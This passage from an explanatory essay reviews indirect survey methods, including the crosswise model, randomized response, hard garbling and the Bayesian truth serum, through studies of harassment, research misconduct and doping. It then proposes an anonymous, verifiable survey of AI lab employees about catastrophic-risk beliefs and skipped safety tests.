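In *False Positives and the "More-Is-Better" Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*, Wolter and Diekmann repeated the test in 2019 with 2,607 students at the University of Mainz and 3,203 people in Switzerland, adding a list experiment and a question about dengue fever. The crosswise estimates for these traits, which almost nobody has, reached 15 per cent. Wolter and Diekmann traced the errors to people who rushed and to faulty harmless questions.

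The list did better, with no significant false positives in five of six tests. This result may conflict less than it seems to with Kuhn and Vivyan, and with Riambau and Ostwald, whose list implied that 12 per cent of respondents had been invited to dinner with the prime minister of Singapore. About 740 of the students saw each version of a list. If their control counts varied as much as usual, a single estimate would have had a standard error of roughly 4.5 points, so a test could easily have missed a false positive rate of 7 per cent.

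In a similar check using individual records, a 2018 study by Höglinger and Jann, summarised by Wolter and Diekmann, found false positive rates above 10 per cent for the crosswise model but negligible rates for classic forms of randomized response. The classic designs instead underestimate the true rate, because some people always answer "no".

Hoffmann and colleagues (2015) tested the crosswise model on people they had tempted to cheat in an experiment, so they knew the true share of cheats. The model recovered that share, while a direct question gave a much lower estimate. The false positives remain a problem, but this result suggests that a careful version can work.

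Defenders also argue that the fault may lie in how researchers explain the task. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch tested whether poor understanding was to blame in *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model estimates?* AI researchers should have little trouble with the logic, but they might still rush. The people in New Zealand and London were fairly well educated too, and many of their mistakes seem to have come from haste.

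Others try to correct the estimate afterwards. Schnapp proposed asking people whether they had answered at random and subtracting the share who said yes. Wolter and Diekmann tried this on their own data and do not recommend it. *The Crosswise Model for Surveys on Sensitive Topics* (Gregori, De Jong and Pieters, 2024) offers a general framework for choosing the statements and analysing the answers, which at least addresses the problem of faulty harmless questions.

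Li (2022) compared answers to a survey after the 2018 American elections with official records and found that people who failed attention checks answered less accurately. But removing them can skew the sample if attention is correlated with what the survey measures. In a lab, the people who rush through a survey may be those closest to a product launch, who may also see the most skipped tests.

### Which method does best

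The next table applies the average error rates from the turnout studies to the two lab examples, to give a rough idea of what could happen in a lab. The figures for the crosswise model are based on the assumption that 16 per cent of people answer at random, the share implied by the transplant question.

| True share | Direct question | List experiment | Crosswise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (risk above 10 per cent) | 22% | 23% | 33% |
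| 2% (saw a skipped test) | 2% | 9% | 10% |

*Expected estimates, before any chance error.*

Lab employees may lie more than nonvoters do because they have more to lose, and they may also count more carefully. Even so, the bottom row is a strong reason to ask about rare events directly or to use records. With an indirect question, a few bored respondents can easily make a rare event look alarmingly common.

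Choosing a method is harder for the belief about catastrophe. Randomized response produced the best result against a known truth in Mississippi, where people had a clear motive to hide their votes, and where an interviewer guided them and they had a practice round. It has done badly in online surveys that used a randomizing device to instruct innocent people to confess. A researcher who can talk to employees and let them toss their own coin should prefer randomized response to a list experiment.

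Lists are easier to answer, and far fewer people refuse them. They make the most sense when the sample includes thousands of people and a direct question would frighten a large share of those who hold the view, as under an authoritarian government. An endorsement experiment suits the same conditions when even mentioning the subject is risky and the researcher wants to measure an attitude.

The crosswise model is the cheapest indirect method to run online, but also the most prone to error. Anyone who uses it should include a statement that is true of nobody, and should ask a separate group the harmless questions directly to check how common each answer is. Every design should include a similar control. If a survey suggests that 7 per cent of a lab's staff have had a kidney transplant, its figure for skipped safety tests is too unreliable to publish.

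## Have such methods worked on employees and professionals?

Most people in the validation studies were voters or students, who risked little more than embarrassment. A factory worker who says that her supervisor hit her could lose her job, so her position is closer to Anna's. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed 2,245 factory workers and tested whether adding noise to the recorded answers made them more willing to report harassment (*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, 2023).

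The workers made clothes at two plants of a large manufacturer in Bangladesh. Its senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated staff. About four in five workers were women, and more than nine in ten managers were men. Female interviewers phoned the workers outside working hours, at a time when they could talk privately. They asked about three lists of acts, covering threats, physical violence, and sexual remarks, demands and touching. For each list, workers said yes or no to whether their line supervisor had done any of the acts to them against their will in the past year, without saying which.

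### Software that adds the noise

About half the workers answered ordinary direct questions. The rest answered under hard garbling, which works like this:

1. The worker says yes or no.
2. If she says yes, the system records a yes.
3. If she says no, the system records a no four times in five and a yes one time in five.
4. The researcher sees only the recorded answers and subtracts the expected number of false yeses.

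If *t* is the share of workers who said yes:

*t* = (share recorded as yes − 0.2) / 0.8

Suppose 80 of 1,000 workers report harassment. The system turns about 184 of the other 920 answers into yeses, so the file contains 264 yeses. The formula gives (0.264 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 8 per cent. If a supervisor got hold of the file and saw a yes beside a worker's name, there would be only a 30 per cent chance (80 out of 264) that she had reported him.

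Under forced response, people with nothing to report have to give the false yeses themselves, and many refuse. Each refusal weakens everyone else's protection, because if nobody gave a false yes, a supervisor who knew this could treat every yes as proof. Boudreau and colleagues expect workers to learn this when a company repeats a survey, and to stop reporting. Hard garbling avoids the problem because it produces false yeses whatever the workers do. It also gives a harassed worker slightly less reason to hide the truth, since her no may be recorded as a yes.

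The software can also fix in advance how many records come out as yes regardless of the answer. Boudreau and colleagues did this by marking two of every ten consecutive records. Fixing the number makes the estimate much more precise when the true share is small. Suppose all 400 people at a lab are asked whether they saw a safety test skipped, and eight (2 per cent) say yes. If the software flips each no independently, with a one-in-five chance, the flips alone add a standard error of 2.5 points. If it marks exactly 80 records, the error falls to about 0.35 points, because the only uncertainty left is how many of the eight witnesses have a marked record. Dice can't fix the number, because nobody controls how many people roll a one.

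The drawback is weaker protection after a leak. Someone who knows that two records in a block of ten were marked, and who finds three yeses in that block, can be sure at least one is genuine.

### More reports of every kind

| Harassment by supervisor | Direct question | Hard garbling | Estimated rise, in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 8.7% | 13.5% | 4.5 (1.5–7.4) |
| Physical | 1.9% | 5.7% | 4.4 (2.0–6.8) |
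| Sexual | 2.8% | 7.7% | 4.8 (2.5–7.0) |

*The estimated rise adjusts for team, sex and other features of the survey, so it differs slightly from the gap between the columns.*

Boudreau and colleagues report increases of 45, 290 and 271 per cent. Only about six of the roughly 400 workers in their comparison group reported physical harassment, so one or two more reports would have changed the 290 per cent figure considerably. Compared with all the workers who were asked directly, hard garbling roughly tripled reports of physical and sexual harassment, which is still a large effect.

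Reports of threats rose by 12 points among men and 3 among women. Men had already reported more threats under direct questioning, so the group that reported more openly also had more left to report.

The experiment also tested two conventional ways to reassure people. Some interviewers chatted about family and hobbies first, and some left out the questions about the worker's team and supervisor. Neither had a clear effect on its own. Each may have helped when combined with hard garbling, but the effect was statistically significant only for threats.

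### Were the extra reports true?

Boudreau and colleagues had no record of who had been harassed, so they had to assume that no one falsely claimed it, which is reasonable where victims face stigma. They also cite a survey of garment workers, conducted outside the workplace, in which 20 per cent reported witnessing physical harassment but only 1 per cent reported experiencing it. Several people can witness one incident, but a gap that large suggests that victims keep quiet.

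Confusion is a more serious alternative explanation. The rises in reported physical and sexual harassment could have occurred if about 8 to 10 per cent of people had answered at random under hard garbling but not under direct questioning. About 9 per cent got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong, so Boudreau and colleagues recalculated the results, treating the recorded answer of everyone who had made a mistake as no. The rises shrank but were still 3.6 to 3.8 points.

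The reassuring script might also explain some of the increase in reporting. It told workers that "our system is set up so that it's safe to report an issue", and they may have trusted that sentence without caring about the one-in-five rule. But both groups were later asked directly whether supervisors had obstructed requests for leave, and they answered alike. If the script had made workers more trusting in general, the garbled group should have reported more there too. Boudreau and colleagues suggest a sharper test, which would use the same script but turn only one answer in a hundred into a yes.

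With hard garbling, researchers don't have to trust respondents to follow a die roll, but respondents have to trust the people running the survey. Each worker told the interviewer her real answer, and the interviewer's script said only that nobody "aside from me" would ever know it. The interviewers also had to enter the right codes, and the researchers discarded all 101 interviews by one who did not. An online form would remove the interviewer, but an employee would have to believe that the software didn't store her answer before garbling it. Boudreau and colleagues think hard garbling suits organisations where an outside body can earn trust over years, and a die may be better for a single survey by strangers.

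Companies can also use garbled records to see how widespread a problem is. In the groups whose teams were known, about seven workers per team answered under hard garbling. An estimated 40 per cent of teams had at least one person reporting sexual harassment, but only 8 per cent of those teams had a second person reporting it. Firing a few supervisors would therefore not have solved the problem, and a rule requiring two complaints would have missed most cases. A similar analysis at a lab could show whether reports of skipped tests came from one team or many, if staff were willing to name their teams.

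Many of the recorded yeses are false, so an individual record is a poor basis for punishment. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) suggests that a company could respond to a single yes by sending the manager on a training course, but would need to investigate further before firing anyone. Visible action can also reveal that someone complained. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) studies how an auditor could randomise its inspections so that they do not expose a whistleblower.

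### Rewarding psychologists for honesty

Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec used an incentive, rather than deniability, to encourage honest answers. In a survey published in 2012, they asked research psychologists about ten questionable research practices, from leaving measurements out of a paper to inventing data. They emailed 5,964 psychologists at major American universities, and 2,155 responded, though a third of those did not finish. The survey was anonymous. The researchers also promised a random group of respondents that they would donate more to a charity each respondent chose if that person's answers scored as more truthful.

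The scoring formula is known as the Bayesian truth serum. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, designed it for questions whose true answers nobody can check. Each person answers the question and also predicts how others will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(share who gave the answer / average share predicted for it)

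The logarithm is positive if the answer was more common than predicted and negative if it was less common. Suppose the survey asks respondents whether they have ever rounded down a p-value, such as by reporting 0.054 as below 0.05 so that a result counts as statistically significant. People tend to treat their own conduct as a clue to what is normal, so those who have done it might guess that 50 per cent of their colleagues have too, compared with a guess of 20 per cent from those who haven't.

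A psychologist who has done it therefore expects half the answers to be yes but the average prediction to be only 35 per cent, because half of her colleagues will guess 50 and half will guess 20. One who hasn't done it expects 20 per cent of the answers to be yes and an average prediction of 26 per cent.

| | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Has done it | ln(50/35) = +0.36 | ln(50/65) = −0.26 |
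| Has not done it | ln(20/26) = −0.26 | ln(80/74) = +0.08 |

*Prelec averages the predictions geometrically. Ordinary averages are used here to keep the arithmetic simple.*

Each respondent expects to score best by telling the truth. Prelec shows that this also holds for people who believe their answer is a minority view. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions, which gives people a reason to make them carefully.

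The psychologists never saw this arithmetic. The researchers told them that an algorithm published in *Science* would score their answers for truthfulness, and gave them a link. The survey therefore tested a request for honesty backed by a believable reward more than it tested the formula, and John and her colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't separate the two effects. Lehmann's (2024) review of the truth serum and its many successors suggests that simpler, more intuitive mechanisms may be easier to test and apply.

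| Practice | Admitted without the serum | Admitted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving some of a study's measures out of the paper | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Leaving out some of its experimental conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

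After correction for ten comparisons, the rise in admissions was statistically significant for only two of the ten practices, stopping data collection early and presenting an unexpected finding as predicted. Admissions of falsifying data nearly tripled, but they were so rare to begin with that chance could explain the increase. Across the other nine practices, the average admission rate rose from 33.0 to 36.6 per cent, or by about a tenth.

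Changing the answer options may have done more. In a smaller survey, the same researchers asked 133 people at a conference about 25 practices. Those who could answer only yes or no admitted to 3.8 practices on average, while those who could choose "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" or "frequently" admitted to 6.0. Someone who has done a thing once may feel that "yes" makes it sound like a habit. An employee who once saw her company skip a test might hesitate for the same reason, and a "once or twice" option would be easy to add.

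### Guessing what colleagues do

The psychologists also estimated what share of their colleagues had engaged in each practice, and what share of those would admit it. A researcher can use the first guess directly as an estimate of the true rate, or calculate another estimate by dividing the share of surveyed psychologists who admitted to the practice by the second guess.

*The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia* put the same questions to PhD candidates. In one scenario, 31 per cent admitted to gift authorship, which means listing someone as an author who hasn't earned it. They estimated that 40 per cent of their colleagues had done it and that only 42 per cent of those would admit it. Dividing 31 by 0.42 gives a second estimate of about 73 per cent. The geometric mean of the admitted rate and these two estimates was 46 per cent, about 1.5 times the admitted rate.

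In the American survey, the same averaging turned the 1.7 per cent who admitted falsifying data into an estimate of 9 per cent. Most of that estimate came from respondents' guesses about other people. If they had guessed that the share of falsifiers who would admit it was half as large, the estimate based on that guess would have doubled, even with the same number of admissions.

People may not know enough about their colleagues to make such guesses. Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, noticed that the guesses in the American survey closely matched the admission rates, and doubted that psychologists knew their field so well. They instead asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands how often each practice occurred across all the hypothesis tests scientists run. The answers should have been much lower than the original admission rates, since someone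 who has once rounded down a p-value has usually reported many others properly, but they were nearly identical. Fiedler and Schwarz suspect that people rely on a crude impression, such as how familiar the practice sounds.

Projection would cause a different error. Suppose again that people who have done something guess 50 per cent and everyone else guesses 20 per cent. The average guess is 23 per cent in a field where 10 per cent have done it, and 38 per cent where 60 per cent have. The truth serum works only if people treat their own conduct as evidence of what others do, but that habit also makes the average guess too high for rare conduct and too low for common conduct.

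Asking people what they have seen their colleagues do avoids some of the guesswork but counts the same act more than once. According to *Negativland*, about 2 per cent of scientists admit to fabricating, falsifying or altering data, while in surveys about colleagues, about 14 per cent report falsification. Both figures could be right if each falsifier were known to seven different colleagues.

### "Ever" and "often"

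Fiedler and Schwarz also objected to the survey's wording. A psychologist who runs dozens of extra analyses out of diligence can't publish them all, so she has to admit to not reporting all of a study's measures. Almost all researchers would have to admit to selectively reporting studies that "worked", because journals have little space for the others and most researchers run pilot studies. The survey counted every yes, whether it reflected misconduct or ordinary practice.

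They objected most strongly to calling the result "prevalence", because the survey had asked whether people had ever done each thing. If 60 per cent of researchers have left out a measure at least once, and each of them did so in 10 per cent of their studies, the practice affects 6 per cent of studies.

Fiedler and Schwarz surveyed 1,138 German psychologists, rewording seven of the ten items from an earlier American survey and asking those who admitted a practice how often they had used it. Their estimates of how common the practices were were far lower than the American ones. *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis* argues that the German survey basically confirmed the American one, because the share who admitted each practice was only slightly lower. Both can be right, since many researchers may have used a practice at least once but in few of their studies. *Is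 something rotten in the state of Denmark?* reaches a similar conclusion from a later survey across countries and fields, which found that many researchers had used such practices, but not systematically.

### Two answers about doping

Elite athletes can lose their careers if they admit to doping. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (2018) covers 2,167 athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games. The survey used the unrelated-question design, in which some people are randomly given a harmless question instead of the sensitive one. An estimated 43.6 per cent of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1 per cent at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* reports that official tests at the two events were positive in 0.5 and 3.6 per cent of cases, respectively.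 Such tests miss many methods of doping.

Athletes at both events also answered a second kind of question, called a single sample count, whose results appeared only in 2022, in *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues). Each athlete saw five statements, one about doping and four about birthdays, and reported only how many were true. The method resembles a list experiment, but no group has to answer the short list. Each birthday statement is true of half of all people, so the researcher already knows that the four together add two to the average count.

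| Event | Unrelated question (95% range) | Single sample count (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| World Championships | 43.6% (39.4–47.9) | 21.2% (9.7–32.7) |
| Pan-Arab Games | 57.1% (52.4–61.8) | 10.6% (1.8–19.4) |

At the World Championships, the same athletes answered both surveys, so differences between people can't explain the gap. The methods also give different answers about which event had more doping.

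Petróczi and colleagues, who belong to a working group of the World Anti-Doping Agency, warn against assuming that the higher figure is closer to the truth. Most other indirect surveys of elite athletes have given figures between 0 and 25 per cent. But when they used their own method, they estimated that 32 per cent of athletes at the World Championships, and about 10 per cent at the Pan-Arab Games, had not followed the instructions for the count.

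If about half of all athletes would say yes to the harmless question, random answers pull the unrelated-question estimate towards 50 per cent but never past it. Nearly four in five athletes would have had to answer at random to turn a true 21 per cent into 44, and random answers could not have produced the 57 per cent at the Pan-Arab Games. A true 44 per cent would look like 21 if about half the dopers left doping out of their count, which is easier to believe. At the Pan-Arab Games, about four in five dopers would have had to leave it out. Carelessness alone therefore can't account for the high estimates, but other mistakes might, and nobody has a record of who really doped. *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) is the original survey team's own comparison of the methods.

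James and colleagues, whose work Petróczi and colleagues summarise, found a similar split when they used both methods on one sample. For supplements said to boost hormones, a less sensitive topic, the estimates were 59 and 63 per cent. For doping, the unrelated question gave 55 per cent and the count gave 13 per cent, which shows that the two methods can agree on a mild question and still disagree on a more sensitive one.

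A German study gives firmer evidence that direct questions fail in this group. Only 0.2 per cent of elite athletes admitted doping when asked directly, although 0.81 per cent of official tests on German athletes were positive. An indirect question produced an estimate of 6.8 per cent. The test results suggest that the direct figure is too low, but they can't show whether 6.8 per cent is right. Both methods gave a figure of about 7 per cent for illegal drug use, so the athletes seem to have hidden mainly what threatened their careers.

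### How similar are lab employees?

The garment workers were far easier to recruit than AI staff have been. The manufacturer announced the survey at its plants and supplied the phone numbers, and 96 per cent of the workers whom interviewers reached agreed to take part. Only about 2 per cent of the technical workers METR emailed did so. An AI company could back a survey in the same way, but some of its staff would then answer with their employer in mind.

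Most of these surveys also asked about things people had done or suffered, such as whether a supervisor had hit them, which a worker would know. Anna's 25 per cent, by contrast, is a judgement she might put at 15 per cent on another day, and more honest reporting would not remove that uncertainty.

The assumption that nobody gives a false yes also fails for questions about beliefs. On a safety team where worry is the approved answer, someone who isn't worried may say she is. The garment survey's version of hard garbling would not protect her if she answered honestly, because the software only changed noes to yeses, so a recorded no was always genuine. The software could change answers in both directions, but that would add noise.

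The truth serum suits beliefs better in principle, since Prelec designed it for questions whose answers can't be checked. But it rewards honest answers instead of making them deniable, so the reward has to outweigh the risk of answering honestly. Anna would be weighing a charitable donation against an expected loss of $2,000 in unvested shares.

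## Could a survey of AI lab employees use these methods?

Nobody seems to have published a list experiment or a randomized response study of AI lab staff. The closest is Chupilkin's list experiment on AI models, which avoids the main difficulty, getting enough responses. A researcher can give a model the same list thousands of times, but the labs have only a few thousand relevant employees, and most of them ignore surveys from strangers.

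The results from voters, students and garment workers still support a reasonable guess about how these methods would work in an AI lab. Hard garbling looks like the most suitable indirect method, because it doesn't rely on respondents to follow a die roll. But the survey would first have to reach the right people, and they would have to believe it was safe to answer.

### Who should run it

A lab could survey its own staff more easily than an outsider could, since it knows who they are and can give them time to answer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only xAI's framework mentions employee surveys. xAI planned to ask for "views and projections of important future developments in AI", such as capability gains. An employee can answer that without criticising xAI, but she would be much more careful if xAI asked whether it had skipped a safety test. The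 company could also shelve a result it didn't like.

Outside evaluators can now get almost as close to staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". Under Anthropic's test of independence, evaluators also shouldn't own equity in the company they assess. An evaluator like this could survey staff without a financial interest in the answers.

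The organization running the survey might not be free to publish its findings. Anthropic had the right to veto a METR review published in October, though Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing. For its November assessment, METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence.

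OpenAI's terms could restrict publication of a survey's results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a survey counted as a discussion, Apollo might be able to use records to confirm an employee's report of a skipped test. But nobody can independently establish what 300 people privately believe, so Apollo could publish that figure only if OpenAI attested to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could at least say so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also sets out the conditions its staff will work under, which lets readers judge how free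 they are.

Evaluators also need to stay on good terms with the companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information, and any of them could withdraw silently before approving its use. METR acknowledges that its reliance on good relations influenced this arrangement. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment.

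A silent exit would do more damage to a staff survey. Suppose that four labs are the same size, and that a belief is held by 20 per cent of staff at each of three labs and 60 per cent at the fourth. The combined figure is 30 per cent. If the fourth lab saw its own result and left, the published figure would be 20 per cent, and readers would not know that a lab had withdrawn.

| Sponsor | Staff it could reach | Who would trust it | Main weakness |
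|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | Everyone | Staff who trust their managers | It can shape the questions or bury the result |
| Evaluator with access | Everyone, if the lab agrees | Staff who know its work | It depends on the lab's cooperation |
| University | Mostly people with public profiles | Staff with academic ties | Few people reply |
| Regulator | Everyone, if the law lets it demand a staff list | Much of the public, fewer staff | Answers could lead to fines for the employer |
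| Campaign group | People in its own network | Worried staff | Contented staff stay away |

*The entries are judgements, not survey findings.*

Splitting the job among three organizations would probably work best. The lab would supply a staff list and announce the survey, a university would write the questions and hold the answers, and an evaluator with access to the lab would check that managers had not pressured anyone. Redwood Research has also called for a third party to survey lab staff, using the same questions at every company.

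Some labs would refuse to take part. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the Future of Life Institute's latest company survey, while five others did. A staff survey needs far more cooperation than a company questionnaire, so its results would probably describe the more open labs. The researchers should name every company that declined.

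### Confirming that respondents work there

Surveys of AI experts usually do little to verify identity. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) covered 93 people working on AI safety and ethics, and relied on what they said about their work and, where applicable, a professional email address. These checks are reasonable when people gain little by lying about who they are. In a lab survey, campaigners might pretend to be employees, and real employees would hesitate to give a work email address.

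For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), experts gave their names and affiliations in one online form and their views in another. This keeps names out of the data file, but anyone who holds both forms could still match names to answers by submission time. If Anna submits her name at 14:02 and the only set of answers submitted around then arrives at 14:09, those answers can be linked to her.

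It is safer to give the names and the answers to different organisations, connected only by one-time tokens:

1. The lab gives its staff list to an issuer, such as an accounting firm, that has no other part in the survey.
2. The issuer puts random codes into identical envelopes, shuffles them and posts one to each person selected. It records who received an envelope but not which code was inside.
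3. The employee enters her code on the survey page, using her own device.
4. The university checks that the code is valid and unused, accepts her answers and cancels the code. It never receives the names.

If the issuer emailed the codes instead, it would know which code each person got. A court order or a leak affecting both organisations could then link names to answers. A blind signature, a standard cryptographic technique, prevents this without paper. The employee's device generates a random number and disguises it, and the issuer signs the disguised number after checking that she is on the list. Her device then removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on a number the issuer has never seen. This is like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the page inside.

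An employee can give her token to someone else, so a token shows only that it was issued to a member of staff. To protect anonymity, the university should record the day a response arrives but not the minute. Any label on the token should cover a large group, because one such as "dangerous-capabilities team, 12 people" would remove most of the protection.

### When most people don't answer

Suppose 20 per cent of staff answer, and 30 per cent of those hold a certain belief. The respondents who hold it make up 6 per cent of all staff. The other 80 per cent of staff might all reject the belief or might all share it, so the true share could be anywhere from 6 to 86 per cent. In general, if a share *r* of staff answer and a share *s* of those hold the belief:

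lowest possible share = *r* × *s*

highest possible share = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*)

| Share of staff who answer | Possible share among all staff, if 30% of respondents hold the belief |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1–99% |
| 20% | 6–86% |
| 50% | 15–65% |
| 75% | 23–48% |
| 96% | 29–33% |

*These ranges assume honest answers and leave out chance.*

METR's emailed survey of technical workers matches the top row, and the garment workers' survey matches the bottom row. Indirect methods can't fix nonresponse, because someone who deletes the invitation never sees the question.

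The extreme ends of these ranges are unlikely, and a researcher can narrow them with a stated assumption. If believers were between half and twice as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share would be between 18 and 46 per cent, whatever the response rate. But the researcher can't confirm that assumption from the data. Campaign groups probably attract people who are much more than twice as likely as other people to be worried.

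Weighting helps a little. If safety staff are 5 per cent of a lab and 20 per cent of respondents, the researcher can count each of their answers for less. But if worried product engineers answer more readily than calm ones, she can't correct for that in the same way, because she doesn't know who is worried.

It would be better to invite fewer people and work harder to get answers from them. If a researcher emails 5,000 staff and 1,000 answer, the possible range is 80 percentage points wide. If she picks 400 at random and persuades 300 of them to answer, the range is 25 points wide, and the smaller sample adds little chance error by comparison. Persuading them might take time off for the survey, a letter from a respected colleague and several reminders. Nobody knows who has already answered, so each envelope should include a slip that employees can return to the issuer to stop the reminders,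 whether or not they have taken part.

### Answers given for the company's sake

The most serious objection to all these methods is that they protect employees but not their employer. Employees who trust the software completely no longer fear their managers, but they may still shade their answers to move the published figure, whether to protect the company or to encourage regulation.

Suppose 30 per cent of staff hold the belief, and one in five of them denies it out of loyalty, whichever kind of question they get. Both the direct question and hard garbling then give 24 per cent on average. If another 5 per cent of staff exaggerate their worry, both give 29 per cent. Even with a larger sample, a researcher who compared the two would see no gap, and so no sign that about one person in ten had answered falsely.

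Loyalty to their lab may lead employees to slant their answers even though one answer barely changes the total, just as people vote in elections that their own vote won't decide. A manager might encourage this, perhaps with a message reminding everyone how the results will look in the press. Staff clearly want to influence policy. More than 1,300 frontier-lab employees had signed the July letter by September, according to Fortune. Signing a letter openly is honest, and nothing suggests that these people would lie in a survey, but some of them would want a particular result.

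AIWI promises not to rank companies. A researcher could go further and publish only a combined figure for all the labs. This would weaken employees' motive to protect their own lab from its rivals, but not their motive to protect the whole industry. It would also hide the differences between labs that regulators and job applicants most want to see, and a careless lab would benefit from its competitors' good conduct.

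Asking about observable practices might also help. Anna can call her 12 per cent estimate "about 10" without feeling that she is lying, but she would find it harder to deny a specific event she remembers, and records might later expose a false total. However, evidence of a skipped test could hurt her company much more than her opinion about catastrophe, so a loyal employee has more reason to hide it.

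The researcher may be able to measure loyalty directly by telling a random half of respondents that their answers will count towards a published figure for their own lab, and the rest that theirs will count only towards the combined total. Both statements would have to be true. If the groups gave clearly different answers, at least some people must have been thinking about their employer's reputation. With 600 people in each half and an ordinary direct question, the survey would usually detect a difference of about 7 percentage points. The drawbacks are that the researcher would have to publish figures for each lab and would miss anyone who wanted to protect or embarrass the industry as a whole.

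### Writing the statements

Small changes in wording can matter more than the choice of method. The typical respondent to AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers put a 5 per cent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, according to Fortune. When the question specified humanity losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10 per cent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. Mentioning loss of control probably made the danger easier to imagine.

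Open questions can give very different results from questions that ask for a probability. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes 3,718 answers to the question "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3 per cent mentioned existential risk, and the share was similar in universities and industry. More than a third of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave such outcomes at least a one-in-ten chance. The samples differ, but the questions also measure different things, since a researcher may think extinction that likely and still worry more, day to day, about misuse.

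The belief statement therefore needs a probability, an event and a date:

- I think there is more than a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause the deaths of at least a billion people before 2040.

The wording no longer mentions "systems like ours", which would encourage employees to defend their own work. The threshold still needs testing. People like round numbers, so many will have exactly 10 per cent in mind, and "more than 10" could give a much lower figure than "at least 10". A threshold of 8 or 12 per cent avoids this problem but looks odd. With a large sample, a researcher could ask different random groups about thresholds of 5, 10 and 25 per cent and find out how many people are above each. This would reveal less about each person than asking her about all three.

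For the skipped test, the statement should say what counts and when it happened:

- I know of a case between January and June 2026 in which my company deployed a model, internally or publicly, before completing a safety test that its published framework required.

Asking whether employees "know of" a case is broader than asking whether they "saw" one, so one case could produce hundreds of yeses. The number of yeses measures how many people know, which can still be useful if the company says that nothing happened.

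The survey's title and introduction should not hint at a preferred answer. METR thought Anthropic's staff survey did. The researcher could ask one employee who is worried about risk and one who isn't to look for slanted wording. Former employees would make good pilot respondents, since testing the wording on them doesn't remove anyone from the sample.

### Confidentiality and ethics review

Answering the statement about the skipped test may breach an employee's confidentiality agreement even if she only ticks a box, and SB 53 would not protect her. The lab should therefore sign a letter promising that answering the listed statements breaches no agreement and that it will not try to identify respondents. The university should publish this letter. If a lab refuses to cover the skipped test, the researcher should drop that statement from the survey there and report the refusal, which many employees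 would find informative.

Universities normally require an ethics board to approve research on people before it begins. A campaign group or evaluator without its own board can work with a university, as AIWI did with Coventry. The board would want to know whether employees could decline to take part without their managers finding out, which is another reason to keep the list of invitations with the issuer.

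The board should also check that the survey doesn't promise more privacy than it provides. Garbling makes a recorded "yes" ambiguous, but a recorded "yes" still makes it more likely that the person answered yes. The consent page should explain this, since lab researchers would work it out anyway. The survey should have no comment box, because a phrase or an anecdote could identify the writer.

An employee might also mistake the survey for a way to report danger. Nobody can investigate a single garbled answer, so the survey page should say that answering does not count as a report and list the authorities that accept reports.

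### A complete design

Suppose four labs agree to take part. The survey could work like this:

1. Each lab agrees in writing that it can't veto the results or withdraw once invitations go out.
2. The issuer picks 400 people at random at each lab from research, engineering, safety, policy and security, and sends them tokens.
3. Everyone sees the statements about catastrophe and the skipped test, plus two others: "I have received a kidney transplant" and "My name is on the public list of signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*".
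4. The survey page randomly gives two people in five ordinary direct questions and the other three hard garbling. Both groups otherwise read the same text about privacy.
5. For each garbled answer, the page records "yes" one time in six and "no" one time in six, whatever the person chose. Otherwise it records her real answer.
6. The researchers publish their analysis plan before sending any invitations, including the comparisons they will make and the rules for discarding responses.
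7. They publish no result for a group with fewer than 100 respondents under either kind of question.

The garbling can turn a "yes" into a "no" or a "no" into a "yes", so a "no" is deniable too. It gives the same protection as the die described earlier, and the researchers can estimate the true share with the same formula.

The survey page should garble answers on the employee's own device before sending them, and the researchers should publish its code so that an engineer could check that her real answer never leaves her laptop. This method is less precise than fixing the number of changed answers in advance, as the garment survey did. Fixing the number would cut the standard error from 2.7 to 2.1 points for 720 people, but a computer outside the employee's control would have to keep track of which answers to change.

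The transplant statement is a placebo, since it should be true of almost nobody. The number of people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* can be checked, because the issuer can compare the 1,600 names it selected with the public list of signatories and give the university only the total. People who signed publicly have little reason to hide it, so this item mainly tests whether signatories were more likely to take part and whether garbling works as intended.

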